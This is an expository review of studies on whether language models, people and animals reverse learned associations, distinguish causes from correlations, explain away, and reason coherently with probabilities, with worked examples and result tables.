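A model doesn't have to produce the missing name from memory if the question lists the possible answers. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on facts like those of Berglund and colleagues, then asked them open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights.

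| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name to description | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| Name, then description | Description to name | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description, then name | Name to description | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Description, then name | Description to name | 91.0% | 27.8% |

After training with the name first, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it usually recognised the right name among four. It can do this using only the probabilities it learned in the forward direction, from name to description. If the four names are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the best choice is the name that makes the description most probable.

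After training with the description first, the same model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions it could answer correctly without any options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before answering, the fact began with a name at least 70% of the time. Starting from a name fails if the model has only learned to go from descriptions to names. Pair counts can't explain the difference between the two training orders, because each name occurred with its description equally often in both.

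In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. The models generally drew more kinds of conclusion from the prompt, but there were exceptions. For example, trained models could sometimes reverse facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Models also generalised better when their training data included conclusions they had earlier drawn from a prompt.

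### Do people and animals reverse what they learn?

People readily reverse simple pairings. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) describes experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people who had learned word pairs in one order could recall the first word from the second. But Chartier and Fagot also reviewed 37 human studies of reversal and found flaws in nearly all of them. Many, for example, showed both items at once or used instructions that hinted at a two-way relation.

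Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, gave people neutral instructions and a task in which reversing a learned pair was a disadvantage. On each trial, people saw a picture or pattern and chose which of two others went with it. If B was the right choice after A, then A was a wrong choice after B, so anyone who reversed the pair would be tempted to choose A when it was offered after B.

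| Experiment | Correct when the wrong option was tempting | Correct on other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Items on screen together, 20 people | 54% | 71% |
| One-second gap between items, 20 people | 58% | 75% |

In the first group, 19 of 20 people made more mistakes on the tempting trials, as did 18 of 20 in the second. The items still appeared together in the first experiment, a flaw that the gap in the second removed. The difference between the two kinds of trial was just as large in the second experiment. Four pigeons in an earlier version of the task showed no such difference.

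Macaques also seem to learn in one direction only. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) presented 31 people with four pairs of a picture and a spoken nonsense word, each 24 times over three days. Two pairs began with the picture and two with the word, so people were used to both orders. Brain scans then measured their responses to correct and incorrect pairs in both the learned and the reversed order. Correct and incorrect reversed pairs were equally frequent, so rarity could not explain a stronger response to the incorrect ones.

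The human brains responded more strongly to incorrect pairings in both orders. Two macaques needed about 960 exposures per pair before they showed any response to incorrect pairings, and then only in the learned order. A second experiment replaced the words with abstract shapes and gave the monkeys larger rewards after some of the pairs. Three macaques learned within three days, but again in only one direction, while 23 people again showed the effect in both. Because so few monkeys were tested, the result needs support from other studies. A study of 20 baboons provides some support. After learning pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy, the baboons scored only 54% when the order was reversed, compared with 50% for guessing.

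Human infants can recognise a learned pairing in reverse order long before they can speak. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an experiment in which four- to five-month-olds learned to pair words with one syllable pattern with a picture of a lion, and words with another pattern with a fish. The infants' brain activity showed surprise at incorrect pairings in both the learned and the reversed order. Eight-month-olds have also shown this reversal in their behaviour.

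These results don't show that people succeed because they understand a relation. The items were arbitrary pairs, so a learner that stored only symmetric pair counts would pass every test. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues therefore treat reversibility as necessary but not sufficient for using symbols. The one-way learning of macaques is less like simple co-occurrence than the human result is, and more like the learning of a left-to-right language model.

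The few exceptions among animals include a sea lion and a beluga whale that reversed learned pairings, and some pigeons that did so after also learning to match each item to itself. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues note that animals may start to reverse new pairings after extensive practice with two-way ones. That kind of practice did not help Coda-Forno and colleagues' left-to-right model, which learned 19,800 other facts in both directions but still failed to reverse nearly all of the 200 it had learned in only one.

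## Can models tell a cause from a mere association?

People can recall a learned pairing in either direction, but a cause works in only one. A conditional probability doesn't show which of two things causes the other, or whether either does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone watching many rounds will see a prize every time the expert opens box 1, so the conditional probability of a prize given that choice is 1.

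If the watcher, who doesn't know where the prize is, now opens box 1, the chance of a prize is only 1/2. Statisticians write this second probability with a "do", which marks an action that someone chose without the hidden information. If θ is the box that holds the prize, the two calculations are

$$P(\text{prize}\mid\text{open 1})=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,\text{open 1})\,P(\theta\mid\text{open 1})=1$$

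$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(\text{open 1}))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,\text{open 1})\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

They differ only in the last factor. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, but the watcher's own choice is not. The prize's location is a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the expert's choice and the outcome.

More watching would not help, because the watcher would see the same record if a machine put the prize into whichever box someone opened. In that case, anyone could win by opening either box. To work out from observation what an action would do, a learner must know something about what causes what, or see the results of choices that did not depend on the hidden factor.

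Text can supply information about both associations and causes. It contains explicit causal statements and reports of randomised trials. Because chance decides who gets the treatment in these trials, the recovery rates also show the treatment's effect. In *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) trained models further on data such as survey tables and tested whether this changed their answers to direct questions about the same statistics. The results suggest that larger models store the two kinds of information in a partly shared way, and that smaller models do so less. But when text records only what people chose and not why, a model can only observe associations, however much of that text there is.

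*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models learn causal relations as associations in language, such as the one between "push" and "fall", and that these associations are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning. Testing this requires cases where association and causation lead to different answers.

### A medicine that makes no difference

Psychologists test this in people with a contingency judgment task. Participants see a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and then rate how effective the medicine is. If the recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, the difference between the two rates (ΔP) is 0, and the rating should be 0. People often give a higher rating, an error psychologists call the illusion of causality.

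Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 versions of the task as lists of 20 to 100 patients, always with a ΔP of 0. The treatments were invented medicines, unnamed ones ("Medicine Y"), alternative therapies and established drugs. One list contained these patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the medicine** | 13 | 13 |
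| **Did not take it** | 3 | 3 |

Half of each group recovered, but more than four times as many patients recovered with the medicine as without it, so someone who counted only recoveries would favour the medicine. A summary table in the paper gives different counts for this list, but they also show no effect. Most prompts cast the model as a doctor and asked only for a number from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "quite effective".

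| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The models made a mistake that people also make. The study can't show which of them makes it more, because Carro and colleagues did not test people and considered earlier human experiments too different for a fair comparison.

A rating above 0 can be reasonable. Only six patients in the example went without the medicine, too few to rule out a large effect, and someone who knows that paracetamol reduces fever has good reason to trust it anyway. But the models rated invented and unnamed medicines no lower than real ones, so prior knowledge can't explain the results. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have avoided the ends of the scale.

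They conclude that the models reproduce causal language without understanding causality. The data don't fully support this, because none of the lists described a medicine that worked or did harm. A model that rated useless medicines 40 and useful ones 90 would be biased but still responding to contingency, as Rescorla's rats did. The models, all from 2024, also had no chance to write out the two recovery rates before answering.

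The doctor's role may have mattered as well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presented four models with the same statistical relationships in different settings. The models were cautious about inferring causes in 92% to 100% of answers in academic settings, but in only 7% to 18% when someone wanted practical advice. Asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases. That request hints at what is wrong, but the models could evidently tell a cause from an association when prompted.

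### A comparison with people

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave related tasks to nine models and to 100 people per task. In the first, participants read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another. The share describing good behaviour was the same for both communities (18 of 26 and 9 of 13), and participants chose which community to take a teammate from. The second task had the same design but used good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge in emails and a decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

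| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |
| Average of the nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.4 |

Mai and colleagues interpret the first two columns as a false association between the larger group and good behaviour. But choosing the larger group can be sensible, because there is more evidence about it. If we add one made-up report of each kind to each group, like the extra counts that small transformers learned to add, the estimated share of good behaviour is 19/28 (0.679) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.667) for the smaller, so someone forced to choose should pick the larger group every time.

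In a control experiment, the larger community had 16 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller only 31% of the time even though it was better by either calculation, which makes this result harder to explain away. However, the difference in quality was tiny. When the groups were equal in size and the difference was clearer, GPT-5.2 chose the better community 71% of the time. It therefore did use proportions, but a larger number of reports could outweigh a small difference in them.

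The third task gives stronger evidence of a bias towards inferring causes. GPT-5.2 rated the connection at 2.6 when the order of events counted against it, 6.2 when the evidence was ambiguous, and 7.0 when records confirmed it. It distinguished weak evidence from strong, but its rating for the ambiguous version was much closer to the confirmed version than to the weak one. Asking the models to reason step by step brought their ratings closer to human ones, but their average was still 11% higher. By contrast, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models in the Qwen series often don't infer a cause even when the text provides enough evidence.

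### Two causes of the same effect

The patient lists require a model to work out whether a cause exists. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, instead told models the causes and asked what follows from them. In one of their stories, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility.

Suppose that each cause is present in half of all societies, independently of the other. Each produces high mobility 80% of the time, and unmentioned factors produce it 10% of the time. If *n* of the two causes are present, the probability of high mobility is

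$$P(\text{high mobility})=1-(1-0.1)(1-0.8)^n$$

The probability of high mobility is 0.10 with neither cause (low interest in religion or high urbanisation), 0.82 with one and 0.964 with both. If mobility is high and interest in religion is low, Bayes' rule gives the probability of high urbanisation as 0.964/(0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. If mobility is high but interest in religion is normal, the probability of high urbanisation is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89.

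| What is known about the society | Probability of high urbanisation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Low interest in religion | 0.50 |
| High mobility | 0.66 |
| High mobility and low interest in religion | 0.54 |
| High mobility and normal interest in religion | 0.89 |

The drop from 0.66 to 0.54 is called explaining away. Low interest in religion already accounts for the high mobility, so there is less reason to suspect urbanisation as well. A learner that relied on association would wrongly treat each cause as a sign of the other, because both tend to occur with high mobility. The two causes become informative about each other only once the effect is known, which is the opposite of the conditional independence that Bowers and Timberlake looked for in rats.

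Dettki and colleagues compared four models with 48 students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study. The tasks included no probabilities, so no particular answer was correct, but there was still a correct direction for each change.

| | Learning that the other cause is present lowers the rating | Learning that it is absent raises the rating | Treats the causes as independent when the effect is unknown |
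|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| GPT-3.5 | No, it raises it | By less than 2 points out of 100 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | No, it raises it | Strongly | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Slightly | Strongly | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Clearly | By less than 2 points | Yes |

People and GPT-3.5 rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they had no information about the effect. A learner that relies on association would be expected to make this mistake, but the three stronger models did not. Still, none of the four models fully showed both halves of the explaining-away pattern. The differences between models also seem fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, which worded the prompts differently, Gemini failed to explain away and GPT-4o explained away most strongly.

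Newer models do better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) measured how much more probable one cause is, given the effect, when the other cause is absent than when it is present. In the example above, this difference is 0.89 − 0.54, or 0.35. Of 30 models and model settings, 27 showed some explaining away, and 24 exceeded the human figure of 0.09. OpenAI's o3 reproduced the pattern perfectly, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed it only when it reasoned step by step first.

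A larger difference doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Someone who assumed that each cause works only half the time, and that unmentioned factors produce the effect 40% of the time, would get 0.55 and 0.64. That difference is also 0.09, so people could reach the human figure without reasoning incorrectly. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, found that people do allow more for unmentioned causes than most models do. The human tendency to treat the two causes as correlated is harder to defend, because the stories presented them as independent.

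Models might have solved these tasks using familiar facts about economics or the weather. The 2026 study therefore replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", and also tried adding irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all conditions. For many other models, irrelevant text weakened explaining away, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning about a given text, also found that irrelevant material distracts models.

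So the best models can apply a causal structure to unfamiliar variables, which stored associations between words can't explain. But the prompts stated that structure, so these tests can't show whether a model could discover it from data.

### Wings and passengers

Some of a model's causal knowledge must come from text that never states it outright. Aeroplanes have wings and carry passengers, but only having wings seems to be part of being an aeroplane. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues call properties like having wings principled and properties like carrying passengers merely statistical. They argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because sentences about both kinds of property have the same form.

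Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this with 208 statements and 84 human raters. People rated statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). They gave "airplanes have wings" 2.9, and still gave it 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". With the same opening added, the rating for "airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6.

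Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model could separate the two kinds just by tracking prevalence, the share of aeroplanes that have the property. Prevalence is itself a conditional probability. Hu and colleagues had people estimate the prevalence of each property, then checked whether truth ratings still distinguished the two kinds among equally prevalent properties. People's ratings distinguished them almost as strongly as before.

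The effect largely disappeared for six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. It was still weakly present in GPT-3.5 (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), and only GPT-4 still showed it clearly (t = 5.18). Across items, GPT-4's ratings also correlated more strongly with human ratings than GPT-3.5's did (0.61 compared with 0.49).

Hu and colleagues tested the older models differently, though. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions as people, which included the word "because", but for the older models they measured only how similar the vector for "airplanes" was to the vector for "have wings". That score is the same whether the claim is "planes have wings" or "planes have wings because they are planes", so the older models' failures reveal little about what they had learned.

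The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer, but it doesn't show why GPT-4 succeeded. Hu and colleagues suggest that better next-word prediction at a larger scale may lead language models to form richer models of the world. OpenAI has not published either model's size or training data. Both models were also further trained to answer questions, which could have taught them how people use "because". GPT-4's training data may also have included the psychological literature that the distinction comes from.

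Hu and colleagues regard the result as proof in principle that a learner can acquire sophisticated causal models from language alone. It is good evidence against the claim that the distinction can't be learned by association, since GPT-4 has no built-in concept of kinds. The evidence that GPT-4 has a causal model is weaker. Writers explain that planes need wings to fly but seldom explain that they need passengers, so a model could match human ratings by learning which properties people give reasons for. Asking what would happen to a plane without wings, or to an invented machine whose parts the prompt describes, would test causal knowledge more directly.

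### A model's own actions as evidence

The difference between seeing and doing also affects models when they generate text, because each word a model produces becomes part of its own input. Ortega and colleagues show what can go wrong if a model learns to imitate the expert with the two boxes from records that leave out where the prize was:

1. In the records, the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. The model correctly learns that opening a box predicts a prize in it.
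2. The model now has to act. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1.
3. Its input now contains "opens box 1", exactly as if the expert had made the choice. In the records, that meant the prize was in box 1.
4. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and over repeated choices it can outweigh contrary evidence. Suppose that one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 0.2 probability of being the best, and happens to play machine 3.

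| How the model treats its own choice | Probability that machine 3 is best, after a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| As its own, and so not evidence | 0.08 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it, because it treats its own choice as an expert's, which would be stronger evidence than a single loss. It then tends to play the machine again and count that choice as evidence too. In simulations of 20 plays, Ortega and colleagues found that such imitators settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while those that did not count their own choices as evidence found the best machine in all three.

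*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in conversation. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model then treats the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and its later replies defend the guess.

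A larger model or more records of the same kind would not solve this, because the model already predicts the records correctly. The error shrinks when the input includes what the expert knew. For example, if the prompt includes the paper's title page, the model does not need to infer the author from its own guess.

### Learning from the consequences

One remedy is to let the model choose during training, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact give the right choice. The model's own choice stays in its input, while the penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The choices in its input no longer depend on the hidden fact, so the model learns that they carry no information about it. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert because they don't show what would have happened after the model made a different choice.

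Douglas and colleagues studied retraining a model on its own actions and their results, a remedy that needs no expert. They used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five had settings that varied and that only the experts in the training records knew. A small transformer trained on those records learned to predict that the lock would open after its own moves, as it had after the experts' moves. After the model was retrained on its own games, the gap between its predicted and actual chance of success (measured by KL divergence) fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model hardly got better at opening the lock, going from 16.3% of games to 17.1%, but it had largely stopped overestimating its chance of success.

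A model can also be wrong about its own future actions. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with diamonds and later choosing hearts always loses, and starting with hearts wins half of the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with diamonds, because most players who started that way chose hearts later. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with diamonds only a third of the time, even though whenever it does, it will keep choosing diamonds and win. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its own wins, that share rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

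Many chatbots are also trained on their own outputs, which may reduce these errors in them too. Experiments with larger models give only indirect evidence. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button recurred many times. The model with 2 billion weights chose the most frequent button 96% of the time regardless of its reward, while the one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. After practice with real rewards, the small model's rate fell from 70% to 35% for histories with few repetitions but stayed high for those with many. A model that treated each press as a sign of knowledge about the rewards would behave like this, but so would one whose induction heads copied whatever was common in the prompt.

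To discount its own actions as evidence, a model must be able to tell them from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models can. Their next-word predictions are much less uncertain when they continue their own answers than when they continue another model's answers to the same questions, and this difference is almost absent before chat training. In one model compared across training stages, the difference appeared after training on example answers, so it didn't require training on the model's own outputs, though it grew during reinforcement learning. But self-delusion would also make a model more certain after reading its own words. A direct test would have a model guess a hidden fact, then measure whether the guess alone raises its confidence that the guess is correct.

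## Can models reason with probabilities and conditional statements?

Logic puzzles test reasoning more directly than causal questions do, because a puzzle states everything needed to answer it, while a causal question usually needs assumptions that the data don't supply. But a model can get a puzzle right either by working through the steps or by using patterns that tend to distinguish true cases from false ones.

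### Shortcuts in logic problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) made a strong early case that transformers learn the shortcut. They trained BERT on problems about a person called Alice. BERT might have to decide whether Alice is quiet, given that she is smart and cautious, that anyone smart and cautious is sad, and that anyone sad is quiet. The problems used 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and took up to six steps to solve.

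BERT can solve all of them with a set of weights that Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand. The first layer reads the facts and rules, and each later layer applies the rules once and adds whatever follows to the known facts. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training would find a solution like this.

The researchers generated problems in two ways. In the "rules first" method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which adjectives followed. In the "answers first" method, they decided at random which adjectives would be true, then picked facts and rules that fitted. Either method can produce every possible problem.

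| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned to deduce should have done about as well on either. Even after training on both sets together, BERT scored 95.6% on six-step problems of the kinds it had seen, but 55.2% on problems made with a slightly changed version of the "answers first" method, where guessing would give 50%.

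The number of rules in a problem partly predicts the answer. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more often true. In the "rules first" set, more than half of the problems with over 40 rules were true. Zhang and colleagues could balance the data to remove most of this pattern, but many other features also predict the answer, and removing all of them at once is impractical.

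They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That seems too strong for the model trained on "rules first" problems, which still got 96% right on three-step problems from the other set. Counting rules seems unlikely to achieve that. This model may have learned a procedure that works for short chains and relied on shortcuts for longer ones. The shortcut is also a conditional probability (of "true" given the number of rules), so the model had learned more than word pairs even though it failed to reason.

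The result doesn't carry over directly to current reasoning models. BERT had to reach its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model can write down each conclusion and use it in the next step, so long chains no longer have to fit into one pass. But training that rewards only the final answer could still teach shortcuts. Testing a current model on problems from both generators would show whether it had learned them.

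### When the right answer is an unlikely one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common and when the correct output is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. For example, decoding a simple letter-shifting cipher takes the same procedure whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable string of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

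Probable outputs tend to come from probable inputs, so their effects are hard to separate. In one analysis across tasks, the two probabilities were so closely related that McCoy and colleagues dropped the input's probability and used the output's to represent both. Some of the apparent effect of output probability could therefore come from how the model processes the problem.

Leaning towards probable answers is also sensible for a reasoner that makes mistakes. If two decodings seem to fit a message equally well but one is a much more likely English sentence, Bayes' rule favours that one. The bias is harmful when it overrides a calculation the model could have done correctly.

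McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it needed less written reasoning to reach those answers. So reasoning training reduced the effect of probability but did not remove it, at least in 2024.

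### Working with a stated distribution

The keas that chose between two jars of tokens had to compare two proportions. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave language models a harder version of this in numbers. One prompt listed how often each combination of three variables had occurred in 60 observations:

| First and second variables | Third is E | Third is F | Third is G |
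|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| A, D | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The most common combination is A, D, E, which a model can find by looking for the largest number. Finding the most likely third value given B requires adding the last two rows, which gives 9 for E, 11 for F and 10 for G. The answer is F, even though E is the most common value overall.

Pournemat and colleagues tested six small and mid-sized models on tables with 12 to 54 combinations. The results below are for four of these models on the largest tables. The error is the share of probability the model assigned to the wrong outcomes.

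| Model | Finds most common combination | Finds most likely value given another | Error in joint probabilities | Error in conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 21% | 62% | 0.02 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65% | 60% | 0.006 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 97% | 95% | 0.0004 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.016 |

Pournemat and colleagues conclude that models do better with joint distributions than with conditional ones. The models did estimate joint probabilities more accurately, but this only required dividing each listed count by the total, while conditional probabilities required selecting and adding counts first. Results were mixed when the task was to find the most likely outcome, and conditional questions have fewer possible answers. The gap in the estimates therefore reflects extra arithmetic at least as much as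 any reliance on co-occurrence. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap considerably.

The models also had to generate samples from the distribution. On the joint task, lists from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini matched the target proportions more closely than lists from a random number generator. This suggests the models were not sampling at random, since random samples miss the target by some amount. Their outputs were correlated, and when GPT-4.1 mini was asked for one sample per prompt, it rarely picked the rare outcomes. No model sampled well from conditional distributions.

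Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained the raw observations instead of the counts. Induction heads can average over what followed earlier copies of a token to help predict the next one, but this doesn't mean the model can report the most frequent item in a long list. Letting GPT-4.1 mini write code to do the counting almost restored its accuracy.

### Knowing the real proportions

Most everyday questions don't come with a table. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about the US population, using ten surveys and sets of official statistics. In one task, models estimate how likely people of different ages are to have ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 means they are no better than giving every answer the same probability. For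 yes-or-no outcomes with several conditions, 0 can also mean no better than always choosing the more common answer.

When Plečko and colleagues asked models to state a probability, the best average scores were 41 for tasks with one condition, such as age, and 33 for tasks with two to five. The best averages were lower, at 22 and 17, when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question and treated the probabilities of the two answers as the model's estimate. The second method is doubtful because someone who thinks 30% of 16-year-olds have tried marijuana might reasonably answer "no" every time.

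On 63 of the harder tasks, a baseline that gave the true national average for every group scored 46. Plečko and colleagues say that if this baseline were the zero point, all the models they tested would score close to 0, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. They take this as further evidence that models lack robust knowledge of real-world distributions.

The baseline has a large advantage, though, because it uses the survey's own average. Suppose the true rates in two equally large groups are 10% and 20%. The baseline predicts 15% for both and is off by 5 points each time. A model that predicts 20% and 30% is off by 10 points each time, although it gets the difference between the groups exactly right. A low score therefore shows that the estimates are poor, but the model may still have captured how the outcome depends on age or income. Measuring errors in the overall level and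 in the differences between groups separately would show which was wrong.

### Do a model's answers fit together?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic identities, such as the probabilities of an event and its opposite adding up to 1. Answers can satisfy these identities and still be wrong. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's answers broke such identities systematically, in ways that resemble human errors. It also describes an experiment in which models made almost completely rational choices when they reasoned step by step, but sometimes ignored probabilities altogether when they did not.

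Current models mostly pass the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on a harder one, the law of total probability:

$$P(X)=P(X\mid z_1)\,P(z_1)+P(X\mid z_2)\,P(z_2)+\cdots$$

Here *z* is something the model has to infer, and *z*₁, *z*₂, … are its possible values. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper, which may be careful or careless. Given the sources' track records, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

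One violation involves the difference between observing an event and causing it. Technicians at a laboratory have charged 300 batteries, choosing whether to charge each one slowly or fast. The model must estimate how likely a battery is to keep its capacity if someone imposes slow charging on it, whichever production line it came from.

| Production line | All batteries | Charged slowly, kept capacity | Charged slowly, lost capacity |
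|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 162 | 110 | 29 |
| Newer | 138 | 22 | 35 |

The older line made 54% of the batteries, and 110 of its 139 slowly charged ones kept their capacity (0.791). For the newer line the figure is 22 of 57 (0.386). If the production line is the only thing that influenced both the charging method and the result, then

$$P(\text{kept}\mid do(\text{slow}))=0.54\times 0.791+0.46\times 0.386=0.605$$

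DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every number on the right-hand side correctly when asked for each separately, but when asked for the result directly, it gave 0.6735, or 132/196, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. This is too high because 71% of slowly charged batteries came from the older line, which did better under slow charging. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging in the same problem. These were the only two clear violations in 70 tests of this kind, so they look more like slips than a general inability to distinguish observation from intervention.

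The models had more trouble with chains of claims from unreliable sources. The table gives the average gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own estimates for the parts of the problem. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 is about 19.

| Model | One claim, all numbers given | Chain of claims, all numbers given | Chain of claims, described in words |
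|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Current models can carry out a stated calculation, but the gaps grow when they have to turn words such as "usually" into numbers. The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average across all problems with an inferred *z*. More reasoning did not explain the difference, since DeepSeek wrote about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400.

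Some of the gaps came from sensitivity to wording, which averaging several answers would reduce. To find the rest, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and checked whether the gaps remained. Gaps remained for four of the seven models, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. Larger gaps also came with larger errors, partly because two answers that disagree can't both be right. But answers can be consistent without being accurate. For example, if *z* has two possible values, a model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the law perfectly.

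Incoherence also appears in ordinary estimates. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for the populations of American census tracts and of the smaller block groups that make them up. The estimates for the block groups did not add up to the same model's estimate for the tract, and random variation between runs was too small to explain the difference. The paper proposes that this happens because models pull each estimate towards a typical size for that kind of area.

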